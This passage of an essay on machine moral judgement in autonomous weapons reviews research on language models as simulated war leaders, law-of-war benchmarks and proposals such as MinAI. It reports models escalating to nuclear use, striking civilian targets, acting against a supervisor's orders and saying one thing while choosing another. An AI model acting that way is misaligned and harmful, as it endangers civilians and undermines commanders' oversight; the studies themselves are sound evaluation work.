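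DARPA originally planned to spend the second phase on mass casualty triage, but Kitware says it began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity, where a defender must balance confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, disconnecting a hospital's server might stop an intruder from stealing records but also prevent doctors from reading them. Two competent defenders could disagree about this, as two medics could about the ambulance. But many cyber decisions also have results that people can check afterwards, such as whether the intruder got in, and we should not trust an algorithm more because it makes the same mistakes about those results as a defender.

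### Deciding like someone trusted and deciding well

The programme has a good argument for copying people in some cases. If two treatments are equally defensible and a surgeon must answer for the choice, it seems reasonable for her algorithm to choose as she would. Following an engineer's preference would be no easier to justify, and a fixed rule would hide the disagreement over which treatment to choose without resolving it.

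The argument is weaker when one option is better. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a choice between a thief and a less badly injured person who had tried to stop him. The unsteered model treated the thief first because his injuries were worse. When researchers steered it to reward moral merit, it gave less weight to medical need and treated the other person first.

Reproducing a medic's affiliation focus could be unlawful in war. Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order in which medics treat wounded soldiers. A medic with a strong affiliation focus who treats a lightly wounded friend before a dying enemy breaks this rule, as would an algorithm that matched him perfectly. Dstl avoided this conflict in its example of affiliation focus by making the injuries comparable. A deployed algorithm would need legal limits that no profile could override,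 much like the prohibitions in Arkin's ethical governor.

An algorithm that shares a surgeon's values could still kill a patient by overlooking internal bleeding. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate to an agent should consider the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions open to it, as well as how well its values match hers. The In the Moment programme concentrates on values. DARPA excluded research on sensing and planned to supply the facts of each scenario in a form that algorithms could read directly. This makes for a cleaner experiment, though DARPA also allowed for separate tests with imperfect information.

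People can also be wrong to trust each other. An officer on the Vincennes, for example, repeated a false report from colleagues he trusted. A medic could similarly accept an algorithm's bad decisions because they felt familiar. The published experiments mainly measure trust and delegation. To find out whether alignment improves care, researchers would have to compare patients' outcomes, or at least have independent experts judge the decisions.

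### From triage to killing

In the Moment does not build weapons, but Cohn and colleagues suggest that their methods could apply to rules of engagement. The methods best fit judgements of proportionality, on which reasonable commanders can disagree. An engineer could present officers with hypothetical attacks, infer how much civilian harm each officer would accept, and make a weapon's decisions match those of one officer.

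Distinction is a worse fit, because a weapon should not copy an officer's willingness to shoot civilians. Even for proportionality, the legal standard is the judgement of a reasonable commander, not that of the particular commander using the weapon. Hu and colleagues could also use the same controls to steer models towards low fairness as well as high, and they warn that malicious users could use similar methods for harmful ends.

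Triage also differs from killing because, when there are too few medics, a medic has to choose which patients wait. An armed vehicle can usually hold its fire, although this may sometimes lead to deaths on its own side. The medic is also trying to help the patients, whereas the people an officer attacks have no reason to care that the weapon shares his priorities. The officer's trust in the weapon shows that he is comfortable delegating the attack, but the people attacked bear most of the risk.

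In the roadside case, a vehicle steered to match a cautious officer might wait while the man with the rifle bandages the wounded person, whereas one steered to match a bolder officer might fire at him. The law may permit either choice if he is an enemy soldier and the attack would be proportionate. Purves and his co-authors' objection would still apply, because the vehicle would be following an officer's priorities without having any reasons of its own. It might also not follow those priorities reliably, because language models can show tendencies of their own when they act as commanders in simulated conflicts.

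Another DARPA programme, ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), develops ways to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. Its teams do not build a machine that reasons about morality. Such measurements might show that an autonomous vehicle is ready to guard a fenced depot but not to watch a road that civilians use.

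For weapons, readiness is more useful to measure than alignment, because a vehicle that perfectly copied a reckless officer could score well on alignment and still fail a test of readiness. People will still disagree under ASIMOV, since somebody has to decide what makes a task difficult and what performance is good enough. But they can debate those standards openly before the vehicle is deployed, and the debate can include lawyers and others who would never have been asked to supply a profile.

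## Language models as commanders in war games

A large language model learns from text that includes military manuals, court judgments, soldiers' memoirs and arguments about right and wrong. Companies then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Nobody writes rules telling it when to spare a wounded enemy. Because such a model needs no list of principles, it reopens the question of whether a machine can have moral judgement. It might have learned human judgement from its training, or only the words people use to express it.

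The In the Moment teams steered language models towards a chosen person's priorities. Other researchers have put unsteered models in charge of imaginary countries and watched what they did.

### Matching a soldier's answer, reasoning and quality

Suppose a language model controls the armed vehicle at the roadside. It holds its fire and generates the explanation that the man has put down his rifle to help a wounded person. An experienced soldier looking at the same scene makes the same choice and gives the same explanation.

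The model has matched a human answer but not necessarily the soldier's reasoning, because the first aid may have had no effect on its choice. A researcher could check this by changing one detail at a time. If the model also held its fire when the man knelt to rob the wounded person, the first aid was probably not the reason for its choice.

The decision could also be bad even if the model and the soldier agree on everything. A model that matched the coordinator on the Vincennes in answer and reasoning would have repeated his mistake. To show that a decision was good, researchers need a standard other than what people chose, such as the law or what happened afterwards.

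### The first experiments, in 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each govern a fictional country for 14 simulated days. They ran the experiment with five models in turn: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human preferences. Each day, each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

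One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no crisis at all. All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even in the scenario without a crisis. Sudden escalations were hard to predict. The countries tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which reviews this experiment, adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones.

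No people played, so the experiment cannot show that the models were more warlike than diplomats would have been. Rivera and colleagues also warn that details of the prompts probably affected the results.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a two-move war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

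The researchers either had a model write out a discussion between the players on a team or asked it directly what the team would do, and this choice alone changed how aggressive the simulated team was. The written discussions contained little real interaction between the players, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background or personal preferences. So even when the simulated teams made the same choices as the experts, they had not reached them through argument as a human team does.

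### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, which did not have to match the announcement. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only written descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

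In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached a score of 450, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. This figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because two of the options above 450 only threaten a strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme option, and the game changed it to all-out war under a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a model's choice with a more violent one.

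GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the game had a deadline:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest score in each game | 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) | 900 (close to a final nuclear warning) |
| Games in which it reached 450 | 17 percent | 100 percent |

The deadline may not explain all of this, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the prompt told the model that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Another warned of national annihilation and told the model to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

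The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory, so a restrained player facing an aggressive one tended to lose. Payne finds it alarming that no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, but the scoring may help explain this. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a later test of frontier models, also covers arms control and non-proliferation, where a side can make a concession without losing.

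GPT-5.2's change in behaviour matters despite these problems. An army that had tested it only in the open-ended games would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious, and badly mispredicted how it acted under a different prompt.

The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. Much of it resembles the work of Cold War strategists, with passages on credibility, reputation and how a rival might interpret a threat. Payne sees this as evidence of sophisticated strategic reasoning, and the models' forecasts were often fairly accurate. But their training data probably included those strategists' work, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the models reason as people do.

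The models' choices also did not match their words at times. In one turn, Claude's output included a warning that it might be "under-weighing the risks" of escalation, but it still threatened a strategic nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 described several nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". This wording reflects the principle of distinction and may have affected its choices, since GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose to attack cities. But the accident rule turned these strikes into all-out nuclear war.

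Claude had the best record in the tournament, winning eight of its 12 games against other models, but it threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64 percent of its games. Its wins should not be taken as evidence of good judgement. There were no human players, so Payne compares the models' behaviour with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. That comparison is limited because the game awards territory for using nuclear weapons, an incentive that states have not had.

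### Tests on the laws of war

A model can recognise an unlawful order more easily than it can plan a lawful campaign. In an experiment described in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 requests that plainly violated international humanitarian law, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 percent, and GPT-4o refused more than 98 percent.

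In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera's design to an air war between six countries and ran it 30 times with each of three models, without asking them to do anything unlawful. The 30 available actions included strikes on five kinds of military target, five kinds of civilian target, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five kinds of "dual-use" target, such as bridges, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Each dual-use or civilian target had a fixed casualty estimate drawn from past attacks, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

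| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Expected casualties per strike, days 1–4 | Expected casualties per strike, days 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | About 1 in 6 | 0.90 | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o | About 1 in 3 | 1.50 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | About 2 in 3 | 3.47 | 24.9 | 37.4 |

The casualty columns cover only strikes on dual-use and civilian targets. Because each kind of target has a fixed casualty estimate, the increase means the models chose more harmful kinds of target as the war went on. Moving the war from the South China Sea to Eastern Europe or the Middle East did not significantly change the number of civilian strikes.

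GPT-4o's results in the two experiments may be compatible, although they look contradictory. In each run, six countries choose three actions a day for 14 days, for a total of up to 252 choices. GPT-4o's 1.5 civilian strikes per run are about 0.6 percent of that maximum, which is a low error rate for a single decision. But the errors add up over a campaign, and a third of its simulated wars included an attack that looks like a war crime. A high refusal rate on single questions would not reveal this cumulative risk.

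Drinkall's experiment provides much more evidence about distinction than about proportionality. He estimated civilian harm but not the military advantage of each strike, so nobody can tell from his figures whether the harm was excessive. Attacks on bridges and power stations are sometimes lawful.

*WARBENCH* (2026) comes closer to testing proportionality, and it includes newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Across 136 scenarios, every model sometimes violated the laws of war. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27 percent and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 percent. Small models made basic mistakes, while the large commercial models usually went wrong in subtler cases, for example by misjudging proportionality when they had several military objectives to balance.

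Some of the failures on proportionality may be disagreements rather than mistakes, since human commanders also disagree in close cases. That explanation is less plausible for bombing a protected hospital.

*WARBENCH* also found no connection between how often a model refused to answer and how well it followed the law. Most violations occurred because the model missed a detail in the scenario that limited what it could lawfully do. The information was in the scenario, so these are errors of judgement in Evans's sense, and a filter that blocks malicious requests would not catch them.

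### Whether stated reasons predict choices

If a model's explanations reliably predicted its decisions, officers could use them to decide whether to trust it with a weapon. The evidence on whether they do is mixed and comes mostly from problems unrelated to war.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) tested models on more than 600 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice some people to save others. Advanced models tended to appeal to duties and rules when the two sides were balanced, and to consequences when one side was much larger. The models may be choosing whichever moral theory suits their answer, but many thoughtful people also think that numbers matter more when the difference is large.

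*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested language models on six dilemmas and classified their explanations by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Nearly all the explanations sounded highly principled, but whether a model broke or followed a rule depended much more on the dilemma than on the stage. This is weaker evidence of empty rhetoric than it seems, because Kohlberg's stages describe the kind of reason someone gives rather than the action it supports, and a person can keep or break a promise for equally principled reasons.

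A better test is to change the reasoning and see whether the choice changes. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, which sometimes acted against their own moral judgement under pressure. Before acting, the models either thought about what was morally at stake or did a task of the same length with no moral content. Llama 3.1 made the wrong choice about 30 percent as often after moral reflection as after the other task. OLMo 3 did so about 72 percent as often, although it rarely finished its reasoning within the length allowed.

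Moral reflection therefore affected what these models did. But it also reduced wrong choices when there was no pressure, and it did not eliminate them. More reasoning in general may not have the same benefit. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including GPT-4o and o1, in which stronger reasoning ability did not prevent catastrophic choices. In that study's simulations, models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

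None of this shows that a model acts for moral reasons in the sense that Purves and his co-authors require.

### From the game to the weapon

In Drinkall's simulation, a hospital appears on a list with the word "hospital" in its name. A real weapon must identify a hospital from a camera image, perhaps through smoke, and the crew of the Vincennes made their mistake at this identification stage. War games with labelled targets therefore leave out most errors of input. They also cast the model as a head of state or a general with days to decide, whereas the vehicle at the roadside may have seconds.

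The games can also exaggerate the danger. A real targeting system would probably not offer a refugee camp as an option, and a human might review the plan before anyone acted on it. Drinkall tested commercial models as they were sold, while an army would probably train its own version. He thinks some of the risks would remain after this training, which is plausible, but his experiment did not test it.

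A small number of games is also poor evidence of safety. Claude played a side 14 times in Payne's tournament and never chose all-out nuclear war. If it had a 19 percent chance of choosing it each time, it would still avoid it all 14 times in about one tournament in 20. The result is even weaker evidence about later versions of Claude, and Payne expects newer models to quickly replace the ones he tested.

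We learn more from a failure than from a clean record. When a model bombs a hospital in a simulation, its makers know that it can do so in at least some circumstances, and they can look for the cause before anyone connects the model to a weapon.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. But it acknowledged that the weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said the department had not accepted its offer to help make the systems more reliable. In a later statement, Anthropic added that operational decisions belong to the military, not to a private company.

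The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the company would challenge the designation in court. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), the government argued that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the military unsure how it could use Claude and might disable its systems during operations.

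Both sides worried about reliability, but Anthropic doubted that a model would choose the right targets, while the department doubted that a model with restrictions built in by its maker would obey commanders. A vehicle that always obeyed could still shoot a medic, but letting it refuse to do so might also lead it to refuse a lawful order. Bellaby raised much the same problem about weapons that can reject their instructions.

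The courts have not settled which worry is better founded. A federal judge in California blocked one designation in August 2026, finding that the government had punished a critic. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld another. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. That ruling concerns the supplier, and it would stand even if Claude's judgement about targets were excellent.

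The violations that *WARBENCH* found in Claude Opus 4.6 give some support to Anthropic's caution. It is harder to say how reliable a model would need to be. Arkin would compare the model with soldiers, but neither *WARBENCH* nor Drinkall reports how soldiers would do on the same decisions.

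## Weapons without moral judgement: the trained dog, the protected symbol and the safety standard

Arkin's governor, the In the Moment algorithms and the language models in war games all give a machine some substitute for human judgement. Other writers think designers do not need to find such a substitute. Armies already use attack dogs and guided missiles, which cannot weigh moral considerations. Armies manage the danger by testing these weapons, limiting where they go and holding people responsible for them.

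### Dogs of war

Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at UNSW Canberra, served from 2017 to 2019 on an international panel that advised diplomats on regulating autonomous weapons (UNSW, *Should we ban killer robots*, 2022). He thinks comparisons with science fiction are largely unhelpful. In *The Robot Dogs of War*, Baker (2021) instead compares autonomous weapons with mercenaries, long called dogs of war, and with the dogs that armies use. The real dog is the closer match because, like the weapons and unlike mercenaries, it is not a moral agent.

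Suppose soldiers send a dog into a dark building ahead of them. Out of its handler's sight, it finds someone, bites him and holds on. No human chose that person, and the dog does not know that the law treats soldiers and civilians differently. Few people conclude from this that armies must not use dogs. If armies may use dogs, a machine's lack of moral agency cannot by itself rule out using it. Baker opposes a ban in *Should We Ban Killer Robots*.

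The example supports less than it seems to, because the dog usually does not kill. It holds the person until a soldier arrives and decides what to do next. Purves and his co-authors object to killing without moral reasons, so they could accept the dog and still reject the weapon.

The way armies manage dogs is easier to apply to autonomous systems. A trainer rewards the behaviour she wants without explaining it to the dog, much as an engineer trains a neural network on examples. Neither can tell exactly what the dog or the network has learned. Armies therefore test dogs, reject many and keep retesting the rest with their handlers.

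Even so, training can fail when a battle differs from the training ground. In 1941 the Soviet army sent out dogs trained to carry explosives under German tanks. By some accounts, the trainers had used stationary Soviet tanks. In battle, some dogs shied away from moving tanks and gunfire and ran back to the Soviet trenches, still carrying their explosives.

People are responsible for what their dogs do. *Principles into Practice*, a teaching resource on military ethics, uses Baker's comparison with a dog's owner to explain how someone can remain responsible without direct control. An owner who lets a fierce dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though he did not choose which child it bit. In 2006 American courts-martial convicted two handlers who had used their dogs to terrify prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

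Those handlers knew what they were doing, but when a dog does something nobody wanted, blame depends on whether the handler should have foreseen it. Handlers often can foresee it, because they have worked with one animal for months and know what unsettles it. An officer might receive a weapon whose software changed the night before, and so have less basis for predicting what it will do.

Handlers also limit a dog's use by leashing it, muzzling it or leaving it in the truck. The Strategy Bridge's *Autonomous Weapons* (2017) argues that newer weapons, which combine cameras, infrared and radar to recognise targets, are closer to a war dog than to the crude heat-seeking weapons that armies already accept. That may be true of the sensors, but an officer may launch a weapon at a place he has never seen, while a handler normally looks at the area before releasing the dog.

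### Eighteen bad dogs or 1,800 bad machines

The comparison is weakest on scale, speed and copying. The American military had an estimated 1,800 working dogs deployed in 2016, and a dog needs a handler, which limits how many an army can use at once. A handler may also have time to call off a running dog, which is impossible with a bullet.

Trainers have to train each dog separately, but engineers can copy a program in seconds. Suppose that one trained dog in a hundred has a hidden flaw that makes it attack children. An army with 1,800 dogs should expect about 18 bad ones, and it would probably notice after the first few attacks. Suppose instead that one weapon program in a hundred has the same flaw, and the army installs a single program on 1,800 vehicles. The average number of bad machines is still 18, but the army will have either none or 1,800, and all 1,800 could attack children on the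 same morning. However, engineers who find the flaw can also correct it in every vehicle at once.

Designs also outlast their original purposes, and people can copy them in a way they cannot copy a dog's training. In Galliott and Forge's *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), the philosopher John Forge, who opposes all weapons research, points out that others can reproduce a design many times in other places. The Soviet Union built T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion and used tanks of the same design to suppress an uprising in East Germany in 1953.

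The choice of comparison can also settle part of the argument in advance. Crootof (2018), in *Limits of Analogy*, notes that the term "autonomous weapon system" encourages people to compare these machines with weapons, and suggests that "autonomous agent" might be better. Much of the appeal of Baker's dog comparison is that a dog falls somewhere between a weapon and an agent.

### A weapon that can only refuse

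Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, ask for much less than a dog's skill. They propose "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, which would work like this:

1. People choose a target and send its details to the weapon.
2. On the way, the weapon scans the area that the attack will affect for items on a short, fixed list. These include protective symbols such as the red cross, protected places, signs of surrender and people who are out of the fight.
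3. If it detects one that the planners did not expect, it abandons the attack and follows a failsafe instruction.
4. It keeps a record for investigators.

They contrast this with "maximally-just" systems, of which Arkin's ethical governor is their main example. A governor has to work out everything that is permissible, which includes assessing proportionality, and they worry that such complex logic could introduce fatal errors. MinAI leaves those decisions to people and can only cancel an attack.

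A missile with MinAI is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because people choose its target. The proposal would make ordinary guided weapons safer, but it does not cover how a machine should choose targets. An engineer could add the same check to a vehicle that chooses its own targets, but the check would then be the last protection against the vehicle's mistakes as well as the planners'.

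MinAI can fail to detect a protected person or place, or cancel a lawful attack by mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an army launches 10,000 attacks and something protected is unexpectedly present in 50 of them. If the weapon detects 90 percent of these cases and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the other attacks, it would correctly cancel 45 attacks, miss 5 cases, and cancel 199 lawful attacks by mistake. About four in five of its refusals would be wrong. Many people would accept that trade-off, but soldiers who had called for help against an enemy position might not, and commanders might switch the system off.

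If the weapon fails to recognise a red cross, the people under it are no worse off than they would be with an ordinary missile, as long as the planners are as careful as before. But Patriot crews trusted their computer, and planners who expect the weapon to catch their mistakes could check less.

Listing what a weapon must not attack is also harder than the example of the red cross suggests. Galliott and Scholz hope to prevent disasters like the one at Grdelica in Serbia in 1999, when a NATO guided bomb hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing. Trains carry no protective symbol. A programmer could add passenger trains to the list, but trains also carry troops. The hospital at Kunduz flew the flags of the charity that ran it, not a red cross, so a weapon that checked only for the standard symbols would probably not have identified it as protected.

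### Painting a red cross on a truck

An enemy could try to fool the weapon's vision. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers put marks resembling wear and tear on a stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed sign every time. Similar marks might hide a real red cross from a weapon. A pattern that people cannot see might also make a weapon detect a red cross on a tank that has none.

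Galliott and Scholz reply that the researchers had cropped the pictures by hand, whereas a real system must first find the sign in a scene. They add that a system that does this made no errors in a second team's tests. This is only partly reassuring, because in 2018 a project called ShapeShifter produced printed stop signs that did fool such a system. Galliott and Scholz want to share the code and data publicly so that researchers can find weaknesses and poorer armies can afford the system, but enemies could use the same code to practise fooling it.

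An easier trick is to paint an ordinary red cross on an ammunition truck. This is illegal, but it becomes more useful the more reliably weapons avoid targets marked with the symbol. If false crosses become common, soldiers may stop believing real ones, which would endanger medics and their patients. Galliott and Scholz suggest checking suspicious symbols with the Red Cross. The risk of false symbols is also why the weapon reacts only to protected things that are *unexpected*. If planners know that a depot displays a false cross, they can still attack it.

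That exception makes the system harder to cheat, but it also limits what it can correct. Planners who wrongly believe that a hospital has become an enemy base will expect to see its red cross, so the weapon will not stop them. In Evans's terms, MinAI mainly catches errors of input, such as a wrong coordinate or a late arrival, and does not catch most errors of judgement.

Surrender also raises a practical problem, because a missile that turns away from a man with raised hands cannot take him prisoner. He may pick up his weapon again once the missile has gone, and others will learn to do the same.

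### Lucas's safety standard

George Lucas, a philosopher who taught military ethics at the US Naval Academy and the Naval Postgraduate School, writes in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013) that "we neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical". He says they need to be safe and reliable, and their programming must conform to the laws of war and the rules of engagement. He regards machine models of moral thought as possible but speculative, and thinks ethical debate has distracted from writing clear engineering specifications.

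Lucas's central requirement adapts Arkin's comparison with soldiers. An army may use a machine once tests show that it complies with the law at least as reliably as people doing the same job in similar circumstances. Testers must set numerical benchmarks for human performance in advance. If the machine is expected both to comply better than people do and to reduce the risk to the army's own people, Lucas thinks the army is morally obliged to use it.

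Lucas places duties on the makers. If they tested properly and a machine still makes a mistake one could reasonably expect, product liability law applies and the victims receive compensation. If they skipped the tests, falsified the results or remained ignorant through their own fault, they should face prosecution, in some cases for war crimes. Everyone who works on the weapons would also have to attend a seminar of at least eight hours on the rules and sign a copy of them.

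Lucas's *Automated warfare* describes a machine that could meet such a standard. An unmanned submarine is tracking a foreign vessel when the vessel flees into a marine sanctuary controlled by a third country. A human captain with standard orders would either ask headquarters for permission to follow or break off the pursuit. Programmers can fairly easily give the submarine the same instruction, so it obeys the law without any view about sanctuaries. The example works partly because little is lost by breaking off and nobody has to die.

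Erich Riesen takes a similar line in the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He argues that these weapons extend human decisions and need no humanlike judgement of their own. People decide beforehand what counts as surrender and how much civilian harm is tolerable, and whether a machine can apply those decisions reliably is a question for experiment. He is right that a philosopher cannot answer it from an armchair, but the experiments would be demanding. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong person once in 1,000 engagements. To show with 95 percent confidence that a machine does no worse, testers would need *n* engagements without a single wrong attack, where:

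(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives about 3,000. Armies would also need the figure for humans to compare it with, which the 2006 survey of American troops does not provide.

The result would hold only for conditions like those in the tests. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of a rifle that may jam more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more often still in a sandy desert. *Autonomous weapons operational risk* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that whether an autonomous weapon can fight lawfully may depend on its surroundings, its set of targets and how long it operates alone. Passing a test on an empty range would therefore be little evidence that a weapon could fight lawfully in a market.

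Lucas's rules on liability are also open to doubt. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) accepts that negligence claims can compensate victims and deter some carelessness, but considers civil penalties too weak to replace criminal ones. Lucas partly meets this objection by including criminal penalties for reckless makers. Civil claims may also fail, as they did when families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat. Product liability law would have to change to do what Lucas wants.

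Riesen thinks shifting blame from young soldiers to companies and governments is an advantage, since a little guilt for many people is better than a crushing amount for one. That may be kinder to soldiers, but it could also leave each engineer with too little at stake to delay a product.

### A character for a particular job

Lin and colleagues also recommended narrow machines in their 2008 report to the US Navy, but they wanted to keep a place for morality. They drew on virtue ethics, which judges an agent's character rather than testing each act against a rule. Some virtues are specific to a role. Good eyesight, for example, is a virtue in a rifleman but not in an auditor.

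They proposed giving a robot a "virtuous partial character" suited to its job and keeping it out of situations where that character would not work. The robot would combine fixed rules with learning. For now, the laws of war and the rules of engagement would stand in for a full morality, so no one would have to settle which moral theory is true.

In practice this is close to Lucas's standard, since both rely on the law and a restricted setting. But Lin and his co-authors eventually want machines with limited moral abilities rather than "ethically blind" ones, and a robot that can tell friend from enemy even in situations its programmers did not foresee. That last ability would be hard to certify with Lucas's tests, because testers cannot write a benchmark for a situation they have not thought of.

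Fitting a character to a role also raises the question of whether the role is good. Lin and his co-authors admit that having no conscience might count as a virtue in a hitman, judged only by his job, but they answer that a true virtue must also contribute to human flourishing. A robot with what they call "slave morality" can choose how to carry out its orders but never what its goals should be. It therefore cannot apply that test to its own role, so its commanders must do so.

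### Where narrow rules run out

These proposals all work best where few civilians live. In a contested town, fighters may wear no uniform, civilians may join an attack and then go home, and the same movement can mean different things. Lin and his co-authors ask how a robot would know that a surgeon holding a knife over a fallen fighter is not about to stab him. A rule about knives would not help, and a list of exceptions would never be complete. Soldiers, they note, use their own best judgement when the rules don't cover a situation, but a machine built without judgement cannot do this.

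Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, thinks people overstate this difficulty. He argues that a driverless car in a big city also has to interpret unwritten rules and unpredictable people, yet many of the same critics expect it to succeed. But a guerrilla wants the weapon to misread him, unlike a police officer directing traffic, who wants the car to understand her signal. Dombrovszki replies that everyone on a battlefield has an interest in a clear line between fighters and civilians, but a fighter who survives by looking like a farmer does not.

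He also expects the weapons to operate only in militarised zones. Lucas gave much the same answer in a 2013 talk. According to Green's *Robot Morality*, Lucas said that robots could not handle ground fighting like that in Afghanistan, so armies would not use them there, but that they would be good at guarding areas that people may not enter. However, an army that is losing a town may send in robots even if they cannot handle the fighting. Civilians may also enter a zone that has kept everyone out for a year, for example if a family climbs the fence to escape a bombardment.

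Keeping the weapon away still requires moral judgement, which an officer has to exercise beforehand, when she decides who is likely to be in the area and how long that will remain true. A book on oversight of these weapons, discussed in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Book Review*, recommends human control over when, where and how armies use them, against whom, and with what effects. If an officer could control all of that, the machine would need very little moral judgement.

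She would also lose much of the humanitarian benefit that defenders of these weapons promise. A machine in an empty border strip can save soldiers' lives, but there are few civilians there for it to spare. A narrow machine should not be used in the places where better decisions would save the most civilians.

### Three vehicles on the same road

Baker's comparison draws attention to whoever sent the armed vehicle to the edge of the town. A dog might also have attacked the man with the rifle, even after he put it down to help the wounded person. But he would probably have survived the bite, and a soldier would have arrived and seen the bandage. The vehicle kills, and it has no radio and nobody following it. Whoever sent it acted like a handler who releases a dog in a town and goes home, which a good handler would not do.

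With Galliott and Scholz's check, the vehicle might hold its fire because of the wounded person, since people out of the fight are on the list. The man giving first aid would then be safe while he stayed close, but the first aid itself would not affect the decision. If he is a medic, a visible red cross on his arm would also protect him. But the vehicle might misidentify the wounded person as a sniper lying down to shoot, or a sniper as a casualty. Because the vehicle selected this target itself, no planner could have programmed it in advance with what to expect there.

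Lucas would object to sending the vehicle even before the man appeared. One of his precepts forbids leaving the decision to kill solely to a machine without human oversight, and nobody can oversee the vehicle while it has no radio link. If an army sent it anyway with the submarine's instructions, it would try to contact headquarters, fail and stop.

Riesen mentions another possibility, a "dream machine" that the engineer John Canning hoped to build, which would target weapons instead of people. It would disarm armed civilians rather than kill them. On this road, the vehicle would not need to know whether the man was a soldier, a medic or a frightened householder. It would aim at the rifle, but two people are within arm's reach of it, so the vehicle would need a way to destroy the rifle without hurting them.

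## Brain-like chips, living neurons and insects

The machines that Lucas and Riesen want to test would run on ordinary computer chips. Engineers are also building controllers from chips that imitate networks of nerve cells, dishes of living neurons, and live insects with electronics on their backs. Some of these might change what designers should aim for. A brain-like chip or a dish of neurons could be just a new material for pursuing the same goal, but a steered insect replaces human abilities with animal ones. A living component might also have moral status, meaning that how people treat it would matter for its own sake. An army could also use biology to alter its soldiers instead of building machines that imitate them.

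### How a spiking neuron works

Neuromorphic computing uses hardware or software whose structure imitates networks of biological neurons. The engineer Carver Mead introduced the idea in the 1980s. In most artificial neural networks, each layer of units calculates a full set of numbers and passes them to the next layer. In a spiking network, a unit sends a brief pulse, or spike, only once its input is strong enough.

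Here is a simple spiking neuron with invented numbers. Each millisecond it keeps 80 percent of its electrical charge, V, and each incoming spike adds 0.5:

V(t) = 0.8 × V(t − 1) + 0.5 × s(t)

s(t) is 1 if a spike arrives in that millisecond and 0 if none does. When V reaches 1, the neuron fires and its charge returns to 0.

| Incoming spike | Charge if spikes arrive every millisecond | Charge if they arrive every 4 milliseconds |
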